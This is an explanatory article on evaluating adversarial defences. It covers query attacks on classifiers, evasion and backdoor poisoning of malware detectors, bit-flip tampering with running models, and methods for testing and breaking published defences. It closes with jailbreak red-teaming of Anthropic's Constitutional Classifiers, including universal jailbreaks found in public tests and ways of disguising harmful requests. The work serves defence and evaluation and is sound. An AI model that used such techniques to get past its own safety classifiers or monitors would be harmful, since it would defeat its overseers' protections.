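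Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October 2026, alter the probabilities without using randomness. Let f be the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ the gap in the altered answer. The defence chooses the altered probabilities p̃ to

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to |p̃ − p|₁ ≤ 0.5

The expression in angle brackets is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, and the constraint limits how much the probabilities p can change in total. The defence also keeps the top class the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In practice, it solves an approximate version of this problem.

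The paper proves that, for very small random steps, an attacker wrongly accepts or rejects a step with probability at least θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, θ averaged about 25° to 28°, which implies roughly 15% wrong decisions. For AAA, an earlier defence that also alters scores, average θ soon settled at about 8° to 10°, implying roughly 5% wrong decisions.

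The main experiments allowed 1,000 queries per image. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack and type of limit | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, l2 | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| Square, l2 | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| Sign, l-infinity | 99.0% | 14.5% |
| Square, l-infinity | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| BruSLe, few pixels | 79.8% | 38.6% |

Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive versions of the Square attack on an ImageNet classifier. One averaged ten answers to each query. The other, called Pendulum, reversed direction when it stopped making progress.

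| Attack | Success against gradient confusion | Success against AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square, l-infinity | 33.8% | 26.7% |
| Averaging ten answers | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| Pendulum | 30.1% | 40.5% |

The paper gives 30.1% as the worst case for its defence, but the ordinary attack reached 33.8% on the same model. Averaging repeated answers could not have helped the attack, because the defence gives the same answer every time. Pendulum seems better suited to AAA, whose altered scores follow a regular wave. Neither test shows what an attack designed for gradient confusion, or one with more than 1,000 queries, could do.

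Gradient confusion has no effect on label-only attacks, because it never changes the label. If users need only the label, the owner can withhold the scores instead. Score-based attacks cannot work without the scores, and withholding them takes no extra computation, whereas gradient confusion adds about 15% to the time per answer.

Gradient confusion matters mainly when users need the scores, but it also makes those scores less accurate. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, slightly above the intended limit and equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. A customer who uses the scores to set a threshold would get misleading results.

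### Flagging data unlike the training set

A drift detector compares new files with the training data, and analysts inspect the most unusual ones. A classifier trained on older malware is most likely to get these files wrong. The check might also catch evasive malware, since altered files can look unusual.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot) tested attacks on malware classifiers paired with drift detectors in August 2026, using Windows and Android software. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the drift detector did not rank it as unusual enough for analysts to inspect. In most tests, analysts could inspect 500 files a month, which was about 8% of the Windows files or 12% of the Android files.

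The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to train substitute models. The attacker then worked out a single change to apply to all malware. This change could increase feature values but not reduce them, and for Windows malware it could affect only 17 of the 2,381 features.

On its own, the classifier missed 78% of the Windows malware when each feature could change by up to a quarter of its range, and all of it when each could change by up to three quarters.

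The results with a drift detector depended on how it measured unusualness. One detector, CADE, uses a neural network to compress each file into a short list of numbers, then measures how far these are from the centre of each class. Against CADE, enlarging an already large change could reduce the attacker's success. In the toy filter, for example, adding 20 office words to the prize spam lowers its score to −17, far below the threshold, but also makes the message unusual, because few ordinary messages contain two prize words and 20 office words.

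Another detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file is from the boundary between harmful and harmless. It treats a file far on the harmless side as typical, even if the file resembles no real harmless file. Large changes designed to fool an ordinary classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

Yang and colleagues also tested backdoor poisoning. The attacker added a trigger to harmless files, which kept their correct labels, and the classifier's owner retrained on them because they looked unusual. With the best trigger, 100 poisoned files were enough to get all Windows malware carrying the trigger past the classifier.

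Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. The compression network has to tell these files apart, and it can run out of room near the centre of the harmless class. For one kind of trigger, in a small network that compressed each Windows file to eight numbers, increasing the poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the distance from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. A larger network that compressed each file to 128 numbers showed no such increase on the same data.

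These findings show that an attack that works on a classifier may fail against the whole system. They are weaker evidence that drift detectors stop determined attackers, because each change targeted either a substitute classifier or a substitute compression network, not both. Carlini and Wagner defeated the ten detectors they tested by attacking the classifier and the detector together, and the same approach could well work here.

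### Tampering with the running model

All the checks so far rely on the model in memory being the one the owner installed. An attacker who can change the stored weights doesn't need to alter any inputs or training data.

An attacker can tamper with a running model by flipping bits in memory. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program uses this effect to change data that it has no permission to write to, though it only sometimes succeeds.

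Because of how computers store numbers, flipping a single bit can greatly change a number's value. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768 and 2 into 0. If the toy filter's weight for prize words changed from 2 to 0 in this way, the prize spam would score 0 + 3 − 4 = −1 and pass.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first bit-flipping attack on the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. They produced eight bit flips on an A6000 card and showed that a single flip could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The attacker needs to run a program on the same card, which is possible if several customers share it.

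Such a large drop in accuracy is easy to notice, so this attack is better suited to sabotage than to getting one chosen file past a detector. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, but GPUHammer reports that turning it on slows machine learning on the tested card by up to 10%.

### Proving which model ran

File signing protects a model until the server loads it. The owner computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a private key, and the server checks the fingerprint and signature before loading the file. This detects a replaced or altered file, but not a bit that flips in memory afterwards. Repeating the fingerprint check on the loaded weights can find such changes, but the model may have given some wrong answers by then.

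Trusted hardware runs the model in a protected area that the server's other software can't read or change. It also produces a signed statement of which program and model it loaded, which a customer can check remotely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and the hardware's design. Memory protected from other software may still need error correction against bit flips.

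A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the server's hardware. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the server produces a proof that it computed the answer from those weights and the given input. Anyone can check the proof much faster than the server can produce it.

Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing time than trusted hardware. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a mail provider could not prove every decision as messages arrive, but it could prove a few disputed ones later.

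Signing, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs concern which model ran, but they don't make its answers right. With its correct weights, the toy filter gives the prize spam with three office words a score of 0. A server could attach a valid proof of that score, and the filter would still deliver the spam.

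## Judging whether a defence works

Many published defences have done well in their designers' tests but badly in tests by other researchers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that others had quickly refuted most papers proposing a defence.

A reviewer can check a claim in six steps:

1. *Restate the threat model.* The claim should be specific enough for a test to contradict, such as 90% accuracy against an attacker who knows the weights and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. If the defence depends on a secret, the owner should be able to replace it easily, and attackers should not be able to work it out from queries.

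2. *Reproduce the ordinary accuracy.* A different figure may mean that the reviewer has the wrong weights or has left out a preprocessing step. The attacks would then test a different classifier.

3. *Run a standard set of attacks.* This takes little effort and exposes many weak defences.

4. *Check that the attacks worked.* Some patterns in the results show that an attack has broken down.

5. *Design an adaptive attack*, which uses knowledge of the defence to defeat it. If the owner then changes the defence, the reviewer has to attack the new version too.

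6. *Report the worst result.* An input counts as robust only if every attack failed on it.

An attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute the claim, but it is worth reporting separately.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Suppose the toy filter's owner hides the score, so that the filter outputs only 1 for any score above 0 and 0 otherwise. The filter makes the same decisions as before, so three office words still get the prize spam through. But a slight change to the message almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, and a tester who starts it from the original message will record no successful attacks.

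Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found hidden gradients in seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. They describe three causes:

- *Shattered gradients* come from steps with no useful slope, as in the yes-or-no filter. One defence replaced each brightness value with a row of binary digits. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000.
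- *Stochastic gradients* come from random choices at detection time. One defence resized each image at random and placed it at random in a larger frame, so the gradient for one choice could mislead an attacker about the next.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long calculations. One defence used many steps of a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it.

Attackers can get around all of these. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the defence as normal but substitutes a similar, smooth function when calculating the gradient. For the yes-or-no filter, the attacker could substitute the original score. Substitution also worked on the clean-up defence. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices.

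The next table gives accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Designers' result | Result of new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Generative clean-up, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that hid their gradients, and partly defeated the seventh. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not lower their accuracy below the claimed level.

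Hidden gradients can make adversarial training less effective. The binary-digit defence was also trained on altered images, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The designers had produced the training images with their own weak attack, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

### Signs that an attack has broken down

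Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | An attacker with the weights can do anything that one without them can |
| Unlimited changes do not give 100% success | The attacker could turn the input into one from another class |
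| Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack missed | Following the gradient should find them more easily |
| A larger limit does not increase success | The larger allowed set offers the attacker more choices |

The yes-or-no filter produces several of these results. PGD fails against it even with no limit on the changes, but a transfer attack that uses the original toy filter as its substitute succeeds. Random sampling also works, because about 13% of the points within an l-infinity distance of 1 of the prize spam get past the filter, if no count may fall below zero.

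The original evaluation of the binary-digit defence contained a warning sign. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack.

These signs don't reveal every problem. An attack can have perfectly good gradients and still aim at the wrong goal.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, because badly chosen settings had made many defences look stronger than they were. It runs four attacks in turn, and each one tries only the inputs that the earlier ones failed to change:

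1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes one at a time.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box search with up to 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.

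The second loss is there because the gradient of cross-entropy disappears when a network is almost certain of its answer. Suppose a network's three highest raw scores are 10, 7 and 4, which gives the top class a probability of about 95%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability gets so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids this:

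DLR = −(z_true − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_true is the raw score of the true class, z_other is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the formula gives −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

This loss uses the third-highest class score, and the version aimed at particular classes also uses the fourth-highest. A filter that sorts inputs only into harmful and harmless has just two scores, so someone testing it has to replace the loss, for instance with the difference between those scores.

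Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench limits its leaderboard to classifiers that AutoAttack can usually test reliably. It excludes three kinds, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020):

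- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero
- classifiers that make random choices at detection time
- classifiers that run an optimisation loop, such as a search for a cleaner version of the image, before they answer.

Defences with these features often stop standard attacks without becoming much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on all of them. New entries must also have a public paper, and submitters must give the organisers the model's weights so that the organisers can repeat the test. An entry without weights may appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

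AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. The organisers added this warning because of one classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved.

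These rules make the rankings more reliable but exclude many classifiers that people use for security. Decision trees, for example, are excluded because they have zero gradients, and randomized smoothing because it depends on random noise. A classifier missing from the leaderboard may still be strong, but its owner will need a test designed for it.

### Designing an attack for one defence

For any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Suppose the toy filter's owner adds a rule that flags every message with exactly three office words. Adding three office words to the prize spam now always fails, but adding a fourth lowers its score to −1 and gets it through. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats resistance to existing attacks as only a sanity check.

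Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and, using only well-known techniques, found attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied and confirmed the results. Almost all of the teams had tested adaptively, a practice that was rare in 2017 but that nearly all designers followed by 2020. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack on an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

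One of the thirteen defences had a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labelled an image "dog", the dog detector had to accept it. An attacker who wants a cat labelled as a dog therefore needs to fool only the classifier and the dog detector. The designers' attack also tried to satisfy detectors for other classes, which wasted some of the change it was allowed to make to the image. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time and attacked only its detector. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected the defence to work, because it was simple and showed no sign of hidden gradients.

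Another defence accepted an image only if the classifier's prediction stayed stable under random noise and a short attack could change it. The designers tested the defence with an attack that combined four goals in one formula, which made it hard to optimise, and their code left out a standard step of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues first produced an altered image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. This prediction was stable under noise but too hard to change, so they blended the altered image with the original until they found a mixture that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defence rejected none of the altered images.

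A reviewer can follow the same method, first reading the code as well as the paper to find the one or two parts on which the defence depends. The next requirement is a measure of progress that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Plain gradient descent is the best starting point, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. If the defence is random, the attack must account for all the randomness. For a defence that hid parts of each image at random, averaging 40 gradients reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%.

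It is hard to know when to stop strengthening an attack. Against the defence with a detector for each class, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps to 200 and used ten random starts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They took this as a sign that accuracy was unlikely to fall much further, though they could not rule it out.

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both this study and the one by Athalye and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. But Croce and Hein, working separately, also found that most papers overstated robustness. Anyone with the model can also check whether an altered image fools it.

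### A standard attack with the wrong goal

A recent defence adds a dummy class for each real class, so a network for ten classes has 20 outputs. Training teaches the network to label ordinary images of cats "cat" and altered ones "dummy cat". The system reports "cat" in both cases.

Suppose an image of a cat has these raw scores before and after a standard attack:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Reported answer |
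|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 5 | 4 | 3 | cat |
| After a standard attack | 2 | 6 | 3 | cat |
| After an attack on both cat outputs | 2 | 2 | 3 | dog |

The standard attack is designed to make any other output score higher than "cat". Training has made "dummy cat" the easiest output to raise, so the attack can meet that goal while the reported answer is still "cat". To cause an error, an attacker has to make some other class score higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat".

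Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, which appeared in March, designed an attack that lowers both outputs and gives more weight to whichever is higher. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, using three versions of the defence:

| Training method used with dummy classes | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% |
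| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 31.32% |

More computing power would not have fixed the standard test. On the first version, the new attack did better in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. The accuracy of 29.52% is well below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model, although the two networks differ.

RobustBench's three exclusions don't seem to cover this defence, since it has usable gradients, makes no random choices and runs no search at detection time. A reviewer could still have found the problem by reading how the system turns its 20 outputs into 10 answers. All the tested models came from one paper, so the results don't show that every use of dummy classes fails.

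### Automated testing tools

An automated tool can save a reviewer a lot of work when running known attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that builds its own combination of attacks instead of using AutoAttack's fixed set. But the program chooses from the attacks in AutoAttack, so it would not have revealed that a dummy class requires an attack with a different goal.

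*Auto-ART*, an April 2026 paper by a single independent researcher, describes a more ambitious tool with over 50 attacks. The tool tests several kinds of change and reports the worst result, which for ten CIFAR-10 models averaged 23.5 percentage points lower than the result of the usual l-infinity test.

The tool also checks for hidden gradients before it runs the full attacks. It looks for three signals and raises a flag if at least two appear:

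- the average gradient is large
- white-box and black-box results differ by more than 15 percentage points
- the gradient changes a lot when the tool adds random noise to the input.

The paper reports that the check detects 92% of cases, but this figure comes from only 12 known cases, and the author chose the average-gradient threshold to produce it. A fair test would use new cases and also report the false alarm rate.

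The yes-or-no toy filter would probably pass this check. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, with or without noise, so the only signal would be the difference between white-box and black-box attacks. A check for large gradients can easily miss defences whose gradients have vanished.

The tool's overall security score has another weakness:

score = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success) + 0.2 × certified share

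Suppose a classifier has 95% ordinary accuracy and no certificates, and three attacks succeed 10%, 10% and 100% of the time. The average is 40%, so the score is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. A classifier against which every attack succeeded 40% of the time would get the same score, although the first classifier has no robust accuracy because the third attack always succeeds. A reviewer should ignore this score and use the worst result for each input.

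The paper's claims about speed are also hard to judge, because it gives AutoAttack's running time as about 360 seconds per model in one place and 1,080 to 5,420 seconds in another.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate every defence thoroughly. In their comparison, AutoAttack only partly defeated two defences that their adaptive attacks broke completely. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack for it may eventually change this. *Auto-ART* cites a 2025 benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, in which the best agent defeated 75% of defences in simplified exercises but only 13% in real research code, while another model defeated 54% and 21%. Current agents may well do better.

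### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose a reviewer picks 300 spam messages at random, runs one attack on each, and none gets past the filter. If the attack really worked on a share p of such messages, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^300

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is about 4.9%. A reviewer who sees none in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

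The trials must be independent. If the 300 messages come from ten templates, and all messages from one template give the same result, the reviewer has only ten independent trials and the limit is about 26%.

The 1% limit also applies only to the attack that the reviewer ran. Suppose all 300 messages have a score of 3, like the prize spam, and the filter has the extra rule against exactly three office words. Adding three office words fails for all 300 messages, so the 1% limit is correct for that attack, but adding four succeeds for all 300.

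Random testing is even less informative about rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker would search for one deliberately.

If a defence makes random choices, the reviewer also has to consider repeated attempts. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the random-resizing defence, they counted an image only if it fooled the defence ten times out of ten. That test is stricter than a spammer needs, because a spammer can resend a message until one copy gets through.

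### Are defences becoming harder to judge?

Researchers have increasingly turned from classifiers to large language models, which produce free text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this shift has made attacks and defences harder to define, solve and evaluate.

A tester can count the images a classifier gets wrong, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer from a language model. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and it may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. If a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score even if both miss the same harmful answers. Attackers may submit any text, so there is no natural equivalent of a small l-infinity limit on changes to an image. Gradients are less useful for text, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than programs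 do. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) defeated 12 published defences for language models, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections, including that the work has become harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that this may be true, but still recommend studying narrower, clearly defined problems, where researchers can measure progress.

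Another objection is that blocking dangerous content should be easier than classifying images, because a model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the context. The reply is that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to show that the model will never help.

Others argue that several layers of protection may make successful attacks rare enough, and that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that layers have protected users and that the claim about newer models may generally be true. But they warn that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complex and secret, and that fewer failures on average don't mean the worst case has improved.

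A system can become safer while its safety becomes harder to measure. An owner who wants to reduce losses from ordinary attackers can reasonably value a lower average attack success rate, but that rate isn't evidence that no attacker can steer the system's answers.

The argument applies only partly to a classifier with fixed labels. A tester can see whether a filter flagged a message, so no judge is needed to interpret the filter's answer. But someone still has to decide whether the altered message is harmful, and if attackers may rewrite it however they like, there are still too many possible versions for the tester to search.

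## Applying the steps to filters on language models

A company that offers a large language model to the public can use classifiers to block dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic has published detailed tests of such filters for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor.

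### The requirement

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give answers its developer has tried to block. Anthropic's filters are meant to stop jailbreaks that would help someone without expert knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attacker can write anything and knows roughly how the system is built, because Sharma and colleagues described the design to their testers.

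The attacker's goal is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a restricted field. The filter has to prevent this while refusing few harmless requests and adding little to the cost of running the model.

### What counts as a false negative

A spam filter's false negative puts spam in someone's inbox, but a language-model filter's false negative may cause no harm, because the model may refuse the harmful request or give a useless answer. The filter can also stop someone who has talked the model out of refusing. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the jailbreak overcame only the model's own refusals and that the separate classifiers were still working.

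Sharma and colleagues therefore judge the reply that reaches the user. They collected answers to each test question from a model without safeguards and had a language model turn them into a marking scheme. In tests with human attackers, a reply counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an average unguarded answer. Their automated tests used a lower threshold. A reply had to cover a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers and at least two harmful ones, so the failure rates from the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable.

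The marking can be wrong in both directions. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful human attackers mainly exploited the marking scheme, and that many of their high-scoring replies were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers. In a later public test, the automated marker refused to mark about 1% of submissions. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that marking again would have changed 0.26% of all results.

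### Why no distance defines the allowed set

Anthropic's post gives recipes for mustard as an example of permitted content and recipes for mustard gas as an example of forbidden content. The two requests differ by one word, but a translation of either may change every word and keep the meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore include requests of the wrong class and exclude many that an attacker could use.

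The allowed set has to be defined by its effect, as every input that would still get a useful harmful answer from an unguarded model. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly use tests to decide whether altered software still works. Many attempts fall outside the set. When Sharma and colleagues gave a random tenth of their testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much.

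Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attack methods to a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. Because the drop depends on the method, an attacker can look for one that lowers accuracy even less.

The certificates described earlier can't cover a set of inputs defined by their effect, so the evidence has to come from people and programs searching for failures.

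### Why one broad method matters more than a single miss

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. If the steps are independent and all need detailed answers, the chance of completing ten is

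0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a method that works at one step will probably work at the others too.

The calculation is only an illustration and assumes the attacker needs the model's help at every step. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone may be stuck on only one or a few steps, so a single conversation could help a lot. Willison (2025) similarly argues that a method that works on only some of the test questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

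Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that partly answers this objection. The number of tasks a jailbreak works on is one of four factors. The others are how much it adds to the attacker's abilities, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic can also raise the rating if a single output is dangerous enough by itself. For weapons questions, a tester can report both the broadest jailbreak found and the most dangerous single answer.

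### Turning written rules into training data

The "constitution" in the filters' name is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The developers turn the rules into a classifier as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the rules.
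2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to them, and another model removes any refusals.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known methods.
5. The developers add harmless requests written by contractors, then train the classifiers on the whole collection.

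Steps 3 and 4 serve the same purpose as the search in adversarial training, but they produce a varied sample of attacks instead of the worst one for the current weights. If a new danger appears, developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because the classifier learns from them which innocent questions resemble dangerous ones.

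### Where the classifiers sit

The 2025 design has two classifiers. One reads the user's input before the model answers. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as the score passes the threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the model has finished.

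Further testing found weaknesses caused by judging requests and replies separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. They found that it worked well enough without a separate output classifier, but it needed 50% more computation than the original two classifiers.

They reduced the cost with a cascade, in which an inexpensive classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first costs c, and a share q of exchanges goes to the second, the average cost is

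c + q × 1

In their first cascade, c was about 1/3 and q about 10%, which gives 0.43 units. The final design replaces the first classifier with a linear probe. Like the toy spam filter, the probe adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold, but its inputs are values the language model has already calculated while writing its reply, so it needs almost no extra compute. With c near 0 and q at 5.5%, the average compute is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's.

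The probe's score can jump on a single token, and one false alarm would cut off a harmless reply, so the system averages recent scores. When an exchange goes to the second stage, the final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the second classifier's. In tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges, combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for those tests using the same exchanges they tested on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though equal weights did almost as well.

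### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues ran the first large test on a prototype. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, the participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded answer. Nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded answer, no report answered more than five. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

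The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes the result much less impressive.

An improved version, trained only on rules about chemical weapons, was tested automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods left out of its training:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | over 95% |
| Extra refusals on ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
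| Extra computation | – | 23.7% |

This is a large improvement, and no single way of rewriting the questions got answers to all ten. But the developers built the attacks themselves. They also set the classifiers' thresholds using their collection of jailbreak attempts, so the 95% would be somewhat optimistic if that collection included the attempts used in this test. An attacker can also reuse any attempt from the remaining 5%.

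The public test in February 2025 let outsiders look for such methods. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that was a borderline case.

If Anthropic had ended the test after five days, it could have reported that every attempt had failed. The result therefore also weakens the evidence from the two-month test of the prototype, which ended without a universal jailbreak.

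The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants found out immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and retrain the classifiers. These are reasons to expect real attacks to take longer, but the test still disproved any claim that no universal jailbreak existed for that version.

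### What the 2026 tests found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, again by paying people to attack them. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack method drew out answers to more than five of eight questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The computation column shows how much computation each design uses relative to the older pair of classifiers.

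| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8% |
| Final design with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design uses roughly 1% as much computation as the model itself, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

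The improvement in security is less certain. If the final design were no more secure than the older pair, 198,000 queries should produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, even if every query were an independent trial. Queries aren't independent, since one person may send thousands while developing a single method. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps, but it doesn't show that the final design is safer than the other two newer designs.

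Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found no method that got answers to all eight questions. The paid testers of the first cascade also found no such method, but experts outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The clean result for the final design is therefore hard to rely on, especially as its test involved about a third as many queries as the first cascade's. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin's success against 12 other language-model defences is a further reason for caution.

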